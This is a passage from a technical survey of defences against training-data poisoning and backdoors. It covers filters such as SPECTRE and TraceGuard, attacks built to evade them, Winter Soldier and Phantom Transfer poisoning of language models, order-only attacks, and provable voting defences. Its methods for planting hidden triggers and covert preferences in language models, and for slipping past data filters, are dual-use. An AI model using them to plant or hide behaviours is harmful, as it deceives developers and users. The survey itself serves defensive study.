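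Clean images also vary more in some directions than in others, which can hide the poison. For example, the features of clean images might have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, while 2.5% of the images are poisoned and shifted by 5 in the narrow direction. The variance is then 100 in the wide direction and $1 + 0.025 \times 0.975 \times 25 \approx 1.6$ in the narrow one, so the direction of greatest variance contains no information about the poison.

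SPECTRE rescales the features so that the clean images spread equally in every direction, a step called whitening. The variances in the example become 1 and 1.6, so the poisoned direction has the greatest spread. But the defender must estimate the clean spread from contaminated data. An ordinary estimate would include the poison, and whitening with it would rescale both variances to 1 and erase the signature. Hayase and colleagues therefore used a robust estimator, a high-dimensional successor to the methods Huber and Hampel developed for averages.

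They also replaced the single-direction score with one that combines several directions, giving more weight to those with excess spread. Some attackers divide their poison among different triggers to hide it from a filter that checks only one direction. In a test with two triggers and 250 poisoned images, the combined score missed 30 of them, while a score based on the top direction alone missed 97.

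The estimator's guarantee assumes that clean features follow a normal distribution and requires a sample size that grows with the square of the number of features. Each class had 5,000 images and each image had 4,096 features, so Hayase and colleagues had to compress the features first. Keeping too many dimensions could make the defence fail completely. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on poisoned data after distillation, which condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated clean and poisoned examples on a dataset of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On a third dataset, its accuracy never exceeded 50%.

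### Attacks that stay inside the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2022, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters on linear classifiers, using poison designed to evade the filters. One filter deleted examples far from the centre of their class, and another measured that distance only along the line joining the two class centres. The third deleted examples that a first model fitted badly, the fourth deleted those outside the main directions of variation, and the fifth deleted those far from their nearest neighbours.

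All these filters estimate what is normal from data that already includes the poison. The nearest-neighbour filter, for example, measured the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour. If six poisoned examples are in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six look normal even if they are far from everything else. Filters based on class averages are less sensitive to a few points. To evade them, the attacker solves the two-level problem from the section on small models while keeping every poisoned example within the filter's cut-off.

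With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and of an IMDB review classifier from 12% to 29%. The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried failed against the same filters. The attacker knew the clean training data and the test set, which few real attackers would know. The poisoned examples also didn't have to look plausible to a person, because only statistical rules checked them.

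Stronger regularisation sometimes made the damage worse because it left the model less able to fit the small poisoned group. This is compatible with Bousquet and Elisseeff's stability results, which give only an upper limit on the damage. The actual damage can grow while that limit falls.

### Backdoors and natural features

In 2023 Khaddaj and colleagues showed that no one can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without further assumptions about the data or the attack. They argued that this hinders detection even when the attacker doesn't try to hide.

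In a collection of chest X-rays, some pneumonia cases might have a small metal marker in one corner. The marker could come from a portable machine that the hospital uses for its sickest patients, or an attacker could have pasted it into the same images, planning to add it later to healthy patients' X-rays. The files are identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the files must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one. Kearns and Li's proof relied on the same kind of reasoning.

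*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found features that behave like backdoor triggers in networks trained without any attack. Activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained images with these natural triggers, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones.

The argument rules out only a detector that works on all data against all attacks. Detection could still work under narrower conditions, and every method above assumes some. Spectral signatures require the poisoned examples to be far from the clean data relative to the natural spread. The reclassification test in activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples resemble a class other than their label. Khaddaj and colleagues built a detector on a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training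 data. An attacker who knows the defender's assumption can look for a trigger that violates it.

Information from outside the dataset is harder for the attacker to control. A provenance record might show that every X-ray with a marker came from one contributor or one registered machine. A trusted collection from the same hospital would show whether the marker occurs naturally. Some developers can also obtain examples of the attacks they fear. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) trained ordinary classifiers on features from an existing public model to recognise three kinds of poisoned image. This avoids training a first network on the suspect data, but it requires examples labelled as poisoned or clean.

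A defender doesn't always need to know how a marker got into the data. A diagnosis shouldn't depend on a piece of metal in the corner of an X-ray, so it is reasonable to remove that dependence whether an attacker or a machine caused it. The difficult cases are features that a model should use, such as a rare symptom that appears in only a few images.

### Filtering image–text data in 2026

In September 2026, Li, Xiao and colleagues released *TraceGuard*, a filter based on the assumption that a few hundred poisoned image-caption pairs can redirect a model trained on a large collection only if they all push it towards the same behaviour. The filter looks for patterns that such a push might leave in the dataset, such as the same phrase attached to pictures that have little in common.

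TraceGuard computes these patterns with public image and text models, so it doesn't need to train a model on the suspect data. It measures six properties of each image-caption pair, including whether images with similar captions look alike and whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better with the captions of similar images. It then finds examples that rank near the top on several measures and uses phrases they share to identify others. It uses the agreement among these rankings to decide how much to delete, so the defender doesn't have to guess the poison rate.

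Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The best of the other filters removed an average of 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 configurations, models trained on the filtered data had an attack success rate, or equivalent measure, of 1% or less. One of the 19 had a success rate of 0.02% without filtering, so it provides no evidence that the defence works.

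Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned examples from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the ones it missed were enough to plant the behaviour, and the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing all the poisoned examples reduced the success rate to 1.55%.

Li and colleagues also varied the poison rate for one attack and found that TraceGuard missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. In a test on another attack, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the method. Varying the wording of the poison then cut detection from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16%. Some other evasion attempts weakened the poison so much that it hardly worked even without a filter, as the assumption behind TraceGuard predicts.

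On unpoisoned datasets, TraceGuard still deleted 5–10% of the examples when they came from a single source and 20% when they came from several.

### What a small false-positive rate costs

Take a collection of 100 million documents that contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. Suppose a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On average it produces these results:

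| | Flagged and removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 247.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean documents | about 1,000,000 | about 99,000,000 |

Only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. If a person spent one minute checking every flagged document, the review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.00025% for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

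A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses 1% of the clean data. That may be acceptable, since pipelines for web data already discard most pages for other reasons. But the loss is unlikely to be random. If the filter tends to flag a minority dialect or an unusual subject, deleting the flagged examples to prevent poisoning will also leave that dialect or subject underrepresented in the training data.

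With two or three poisoned documents left, an attack that needs 250 would fail. An attacker who knew the filter's recall could plant 25,000, of which about 250 would survive. Even when only 250 are planted, some attacks could still succeed, because 2.5 survivors is only an average. Poisoned documents in one attack often resemble one another, so the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that catches every poisoned document in 99 attacks and none in the hundredth also has an average recall of 99%.

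At TraceGuard's average rates, filtering the same collection would leave four poisoned documents and delete 5.4 million clean ones. This estimate is optimistic because TraceGuard's averages come from attacks with far higher poison rates.

### Poison that reads like ordinary text

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones. The benign examples were mathematics questions with answers, and the poisoned ones also looked like relevant, well-written training data. The poison was meant to make the finished model reveal questions other people had contributed. For one model, the share of those questions an attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

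Furukawa and Oprea tried three text-anomaly detectors, each on the instructions, the responses and the two together, and a language model that judged the quality of each instruction-response pair. Five of these ten configurations found no poison. The best configuration, which applied a detector called CVDD to the responses, found 39% of the poison, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another detector found 40% of the poisoned instructions, but only 2% of the instructions it flagged were poisoned. That 40% probably represents about two of five distinct instructions, because Furukawa and Oprea deleted duplicate texts before running the detectors.

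These filters did not use a description of the attack. Even a defender who knew what the attacker wanted the model to say may not find that text by searching the training data, because it need not be there. In *Winter Soldier* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues trained language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt when neither appeared in the training data. They adapted gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, from images to text. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

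*Winter Soldier* presents a method meant to show a dataset's owner whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's 20 most likely choices. The owner picks the response at random from a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so a model that never saw the dataset has a 0.04% chance of matching each token and about a one in $10^{17}$ chance of matching five in a row. An attacker could use the same method to teach a model a harmful response, and a search for that response in the data would find nothing.

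### Subliminal learning and Phantom Transfer

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, a model trained on strings of numbers from a model that prefers owls can come to express the same preference. The effect nearly disappeared when the two models came from different families. A likely explanation is that models with the same starting parameters respond similarly to training, so imitating one model's output can also reproduce some of its other behaviour.

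In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a related attack that does work across model families. It makes the trained model favour a subject the attacker chooses, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They released the paper in February 2026 and later revised it to cover 11 data-level defences, including a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random.

The defender had advantages that no real defender would have. One version of a language-model judge received a full description of the attack, including its target and sample texts. A word-frequency filter could compare the suspect dataset with a clean version of it. A classifier was trained on actual poison for the four subjects under test. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, named the attacker's subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data, which models trained on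 clean data almost never did.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, general reference data | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, clean version of the dataset | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge without a description of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Judge with a full description | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
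| Rewording of every answer by another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Isolation forest (a general outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points may be chance. The classifier stopped only the Stalin attack. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewording marginal. That seems to understate the effect for Reagan, where the rate fell from 78% to 24%, although the rate rose for the United Kingdom.

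The word-frequency filter and the judge both caught every poisoned example of a conventional backdoor, so poor design alone does not explain their failure on the Phantom Transfer data. There they flagged less than 6% of the examples, about the same share as they flagged by mistake in clean data.

Every example in these datasets was poisoned, which made the test much harsher for some defences than for others. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE look for an unusual minority, and these datasets had none. These three methods also used features from a general-purpose sentence model instead of a network trained on the suspect data, so they lacked the amplification that makes them work on images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle a small amount of this poison in a mostly clean dataset. A backdoored version of the attack, which mixed poisoned and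 clean examples equally, was a fairer test of the judge and the rewording, and the attack survived both.

The attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the dataset rather than their number, so it is better suited to someone who publishes an entire fine-tuning dataset than to someone who can add a few examples to another person's.

Draganov and colleagues advise developers to combine provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the finished model, including methods that examine its internal workings. In their own audits, direct questions raised suspicion in every test of a model with the ordinary version of the attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questions worked considerably less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

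## 2018–2026: Variation from random seeds, data order and sampling

A developer who deletes suspect examples and retrains will get a somewhat different model even if those examples were harmless, because the starting parameters and data order are random. To tell whether poison, or its removal, changed a model, the developer has to know how large these chance differences are.

The textbook expectation was that variance grows with model size. Geman and colleagues wrote in 1992 that a neural network's bias falls and its variance rises as it gains hidden units. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) reread the 1992 experiments and noticed that the measurements for neural networks did not show this. Geman and colleagues had attributed the mismatch to training that had not converged.

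### Variance in wide networks

Neal and colleagues drew 50 bootstrap samples from each training set, trained a network with one hidden layer on each sample, and measured how much the networks' predictions for the same test images varied. They repeated this at many widths (numbers of hidden units). Both variance and bias fell as the networks got wider, even with only 100 training images.

They then separated two sources of variance. Let $S$ be the training sample and $O$ the random choices made during training, such as the starting parameters. The variance of a prediction $h(x)$ is

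$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_O(h(x)\mid S)\big]}_{\text{from training}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_O[h(x)\mid S]\big)}_{\text{from the sample}}.$$

The first term measures how much networks trained on the same sample disagree, and the second measures how much their average changes from one sample to another. The experiment trained 100 networks at each width, using ten samples and ten seeds per sample. Once the networks were large enough to fit the data, the first term shrank with width, while the second rose slowly and levelled off. Most of the remaining variance in wide networks therefore came from the sample.

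Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into two halves and trained a network on each, to avoid the overlap between bootstrap samples. They used three random splits and 34-layer networks from an eighth to four times the usual width. As width increased, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. Variance was small compared with bias, so the total error still fell.

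Yang and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which this hump appears. The correct answer is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. The network has $p$ hidden units, each a fixed random combination of the inputs, and learns only how to weight those units. With $p$ smaller than $d$, it can recover only part of the true rule, on average a share $\gamma = p/d$, and the random combinations determine which part. With plentiful data and almost no regularisation, the squared bias is $(1-\gamma)^2$ and the variance is $\gamma(1-\gamma)$:

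| Hidden units per input | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Very small networks all recover almost nothing and large ones all recover everything, so networks with different starting values disagree most at intermediate sizes. The example assumes unlimited data, so all the variance comes from the random first layer. It therefore explains the training term in Neal's decomposition better than the sampling term. For real networks, Yang and colleagues could only conjecture that regularisation reduces the variance.

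### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, had looked at total error instead. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, and peaked when the model had 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training label exactly. At that size the model could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called double descent. A small neural network and random forests (averages of many decision trees) had similar curves.

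Their explanation is that a model at the peak has barely enough capacity to fit every label, so it needs extreme weights. A larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. In one illustration, a model with 40 features needed weights of overall size 695 to pass through ten points, while one with 4,000 features needed only 159.

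Belkin and colleagues did not measure variance, but Yang and colleagues' results fit their curve. If bias falls and variance has a hump, total error has a second peak only when the hump is large enough, which Yang and colleagues achieved by replacing some training labels with random ones. A model near the peak is therefore a poor choice for data that may contain many wrong labels. Even a large network may not be past the peak, since Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly could take about a billion parameters, more than many networks for that dataset had.

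### Equal scores, different behaviour

Early in an epidemic, case counts show only how fast infections grow. That rate is $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the daily rate at which one person infects others and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$, or if $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$. Both pairs fit the early counts equally well, but under the standard equations 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and 30% with the second.

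D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use an epidemic model of this kind to introduce underspecification, which means that the training data and the ordinary test do not determine which of many equally good models a developer will get. To look for it in image recognition, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from one pretrained model. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings, and the last three tests use degraded versions of the ordinary images.

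| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on degraded images.

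Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease also varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues then pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same. All 100 models agreed closely with human ratings, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

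### How much of the spread comes from the test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested whether the runs that score best on an ordinary test are really better. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other.

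Suppose that every run gets most images right, but that 900 ambiguous ones are effectively coin tosses, independent of one another. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{900}/2 = 15$ images, or 0.15 points, although no run is better than any other. More generally, if a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets image $i$ wrong and the errors are independent, the variance in test error is

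$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Using the measured error rates, this formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Luck on individual images would average out over an unlimited supply of new ones. Jordan estimated that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on such a supply, varied by only 0.033 points between runs, so retraining many times and keeping the network with the best test score would barely improve it. This held only for fully trained networks. After four passes through the data instead of 64, true accuracy varied by 0.52 points.

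Jordan's findings are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. On ObjectNet, but not on ordinary ImageNet, D'Amour and colleagues found that their copies varied more than randomly distributed errors would produce. Jordan found that true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on the ordinary ImageNet test but by 0.257 on a set of sketches, and could not explain why unfamiliar data had this effect. Fine-tuning was another exception, as the true accuracy of BERT-Large varied by 2.08 points over 1,000 runs on a paraphrase task, ten times as much as the smaller BERT-Base.

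Models with nearly equal average accuracy can also disagree on many individual inputs. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet images. A patient with an ambiguous scan could get different diagnoses from equally accurate copies of a model.

### Seeds, order and data in language models

Pretraining a language model repeatedly is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models or a few runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, but each seed changed the starting parameters and how documents were grouped into batches. Average accuracy was generally consistent between seeds, except in two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked during training.

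Individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, two seeds would then give the same answer about 63% of the time. Larger models may agree more. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities across seeds and found that the larger models became more alike again late in training, while the smallest never did.

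Starting parameters and data order seem to cause about the same amount of variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to be sure, but the results are consistent with the finding that training magnifies tiny differences, so almost any one source of randomness produces most of the spread. Jordan reproduced that finding on images.

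Published error bars can still be misleading. The three training runs with different seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) all used the same data order because the training code never passed the seed to the shuffling routine.

Drawing a new sample of training data has an effect of similar size. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports on models trained on random selections from a web collection. When the selection was redrawn, average scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.26 points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.45 points at 3.33 billion. When the training seed was changed instead, the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.09 points. Each figure comes from three runs, so it is uncertain which source causes more variation.

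The data draw mattered more than the training seed in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), which combined three draws with eight training seeds in reinforcement learning for agents. The draw accounted for roughly a fifth of the variance on two easier tasks and 48% on the hardest, while the training seed accounted for no more than 10% on any task. The freshly drawn batches differed mainly in how much useful corrective signal they happened to contain.

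These spreads are small compared with the effect of a major change in the data. In the 72-run grid from *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), mixing synthetic text into web text raised scores by about five points, while scores varied between seeds by 0.16 to 0.49. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web pages with five seeds each, and the worst run with one method beat the best run with the other.

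Smaller effects are harder to establish. Some developers briefly train a model on strings of artificial symbols before training it on natural language. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), this raised the average score of 3-billion-parameter models by 1.7 to 1.9 points across all three seeds, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. For some 154-million-parameter models in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), the technique helped in one run and hurt in another with identical settings. A developer who can do only one run can roughly estimate the noise from how much the score varies between the model's last few saved versions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, across benchmarks, this variation closely tracked the spread in scores among ten separately trained 1-billion-parameter models.

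Fine-tuning is noisier. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on one reasoning task had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points over five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the error bar that people usually quote for a test set of limited size. This is closer to Jordan's result for BERT-Large than to the one for CIFAR-10.

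Part of this noise may come from pretraining. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixtures of the two. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixtures ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Choosing models by pretraining loss hardly helped, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest losses reached 30%.

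Neither the starting parameters nor the data order made a model good by itself. When Yang and Park combined one run's starting parameters with another's data order, the first run's score did not predict the result. They could transfer the ability to two poor models by training them to copy a good model's internal representation of the cities, which raised their accuracy on the mixtures to 27–28%. Training them to copy the good model's outputs did not help. The task is artificial, and the size of the effect in large language models is unknown, although Yang and Park reproduced the transfer in models with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

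### An attack that changes only the order

Stochastic gradient descent can learn from small batches because a random batch is right on average. If each of $N$ batches is equally likely to come next, the expected gradient equals the gradient on the whole dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L_i(\theta)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta).$$

An attacker who chooses the next batch can break this equality without touching an example. Shumailov and colleagues write the result of one pass, with step size $\eta$, as

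$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + \dots$$

The second sum is the correction that depends on batch order, because it includes each pair of batches only in the order they came. Training on batch $k$ moves the parameters, which changes the gradient that batch $j$ later produces.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter that starts at 0 and trains on 200 batches. Half the batches pull the parameter towards 10 and half towards 0, each moving it a tenth of the remaining distance. A random order leaves the parameter near 5, give or take about 1. If all the batches that pull towards 10 come first, it climbs almost to 10 and then falls back almost to 0. In the reverse order, it ends near 10. The model sees every batch once in each case, but the later batches largely erase the effect of the earlier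 ones. A random shuffle would produce each of these two extreme orders about once in $10^{59}$ tries.

In the attack by Shumailov and colleagues, compromised software trains its own small model on the same batches as the victim's model during the first pass through the data. It then sorts the data by the small model's loss, for example from easy to hard, so it needs no access to the victim's model. Sorting whole batches cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. Sorting individual examples into new batches cut it to between 18% and 31%. Regrouping does more damage because a batch of only easy or only hard examples gives a misleading gradient every time, while a reordered batch is still a random mixture. On news articles, where reordering whole batches had no effect, regrouping lowered accuracy from 91% to as little as 57%. A single attacked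 pass could slow training or undo earlier progress.

An attacker with less control does less damage. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker chose only a short sequence of examples, out of 60,000, for the start of training. Accuracy fell modestly, but the model kept learning.

The most extreme effect of order comes from an artificial task, modular arithmetic, in LeDoux's *The Order Is The Message* (2026). Models trained on 0.3% of all possible problems reached 0.3% test accuracy after 5,000 passes when each pass had a new random order. With either of two orders that stayed the same in every pass, one of them initially random, accuracy reached 99.5% within 700 passes. Another order prevented learning entirely. Effects on natural text are milder. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), language models did better when the same documents came in order of difficulty than when they were shuffled.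 In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), the differences in training stability between orders narrowed as models got larger.

A verifiable shuffle would prevent most ordering attacks. The developer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the dataset, which fixes its contents. The developer then seeds a standard shuffling program with a random number that nobody could have predicted or chosen, such as the result of a later public draw. An auditor with the same data can rerun the program and compare its output with a record of what the model received. Any sorting or regrouping would show up as a mismatch, as would the repetitions and omissions used to create backdoors from genuine images.

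The random number has to come after the fingerprint, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise try hundreds of seeds and keep the most useful one. Yang and Park's results suggest that the choice of seed could matter even when ordinary test scores barely differ. The program should also draw a new order for each pass, since LeDoux's model learned from a random order that was repeated. The record must come from a part of the system that the attacker does not control, or compromised software could log one order and deliver another. Verifying the shuffle does not protect against poison already in the dataset.

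### A sample that misses some of the users

A random shuffle cannot correct a sample that came from the wrong people. Retraining with new seeds will not expose the problem either, because every run learns from the same skewed sample and tends to make the same mistakes.

For example, a company might want a single estimate of how long a delivery takes. City deliveries average 60 minutes and rural ones 70, both with a standard deviation of 10. Rural customers are 20% of users but only 1% of the sample. The true average over users is 62 minutes, but the sample average will be about 60.1, however many deliveries the company records.

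Reweighting corrects this by counting each rural delivery $0.20/0.01 = 20$ times and each city delivery $0.80/0.99 \approx 0.81$ times. The price is higher variance, because the estimate now relies heavily on a few records. The effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. For 10,000 deliveries, 100 of them rural, it is about 2,150. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the size of the sample:

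| Deliveries | Method | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unweighted | 3.61 | 1.00 | 4.61 |
| 100 | Reweighted | 0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| 10,000 | Unweighted | 3.61 | 0.01 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | Reweighted | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Reweighting does not reduce the error in a sample of 100 deliveries with only one rural delivery, but it removes nearly all the error in a sample of 10,000. It adds no information about rural deliveries, so an estimate for that group alone still relies on the 100 rural records in the larger sample.

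Weights also multiply the effect of poison. Ten false rural records are 0.1% of the data but carry 2% of the total weight, so an attacker who can choose which group a record belongs to will choose the rarest. Weighting may have little effect on large networks, because a network that can fit every training example perfectly has zero loss however the examples are weighted.

Reweighting requires knowing the mix of users, which may change. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) instead trains for the worst-off group, by choosing the parameters that minimise the largest average loss in any group $g$:

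$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The average loss over any mixture of the groups cannot exceed the loss of the worst group, so lowering the worst group's loss also limits the harm if rural customers become half of all users. With large networks, the method works only if regularisation is strong enough. Otherwise the network can memorise a small group's few examples, reach a low training loss for every group and still do badly on new examples from the small group.

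With squared error as the loss, the delivery estimate that minimizes the worst-off group's loss is 65 minutes, which gives both groups a loss of 125. An estimate of 62 minutes would reduce the average loss over users to 116 and the city customers' loss to 104, but raise the rural customers' loss to 164.

Noisy labels distort this calculation because the method treats a group with unreliable records the same as a group that the model serves badly. If the variance of the recorded rural times is $\sigma^2$, the worst-group answer is $60 + \sigma^2/20$ until it reaches 70. Suppose an attacker alters ten of the 100 rural records, adding 32 minutes to five and subtracting 32 from the other five. The rural average stays at 70, so the plain and reweighted estimates don't change. But the variance roughly doubles, from 100 to about 200, and the worst-group answer rises from 65 to 70. The loss for city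 customers, who are now actually the worst-off group, rises from 125 to 200. The attacker needed to change only 0.1% of the records, although a person could check all 100 rural records before training.

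## 2020–2026: Splitting the data and voting, with provable limits on poisoning

Some defences limit the influence of every training example, so they don't need to tell poisoned examples from clean ones, as a filter does. They grew out of bagging, in which models trained on resampled data vote. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and that bagging should dilute their effect as it does for other outliers, especially if the resampling picks the most outlying examples less often. This was a reasonable expectation but not a guarantee, because in ordinary bagging a single poisoned example ends up in the training data of most of the models.

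Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee by letting each example reach only one model.

### From votes to a certified radius

Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains one model on each part, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. A hash function, which computes a number from an example's content, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$. Because an example's part depends only on the example itself, inserting one example changes only one part. If the dataset were cut into consecutive blocks instead, inserting one example at the start would push others across the boundaries and change many parts.

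Training also has to be repeatable. Otherwise, retraining on the same part could produce a different model and change the vote even where the data had not changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part before training and fixed the random seed.

Inserting or removing one example then changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, then after $m$ changes the winner still has at least $n_1 - m$ and no rival has more than $n_2 + m$. When ties favour the winner, the prediction is safe as long as $n_1 - m \ge n_2 + m$, so the certified radius is

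$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

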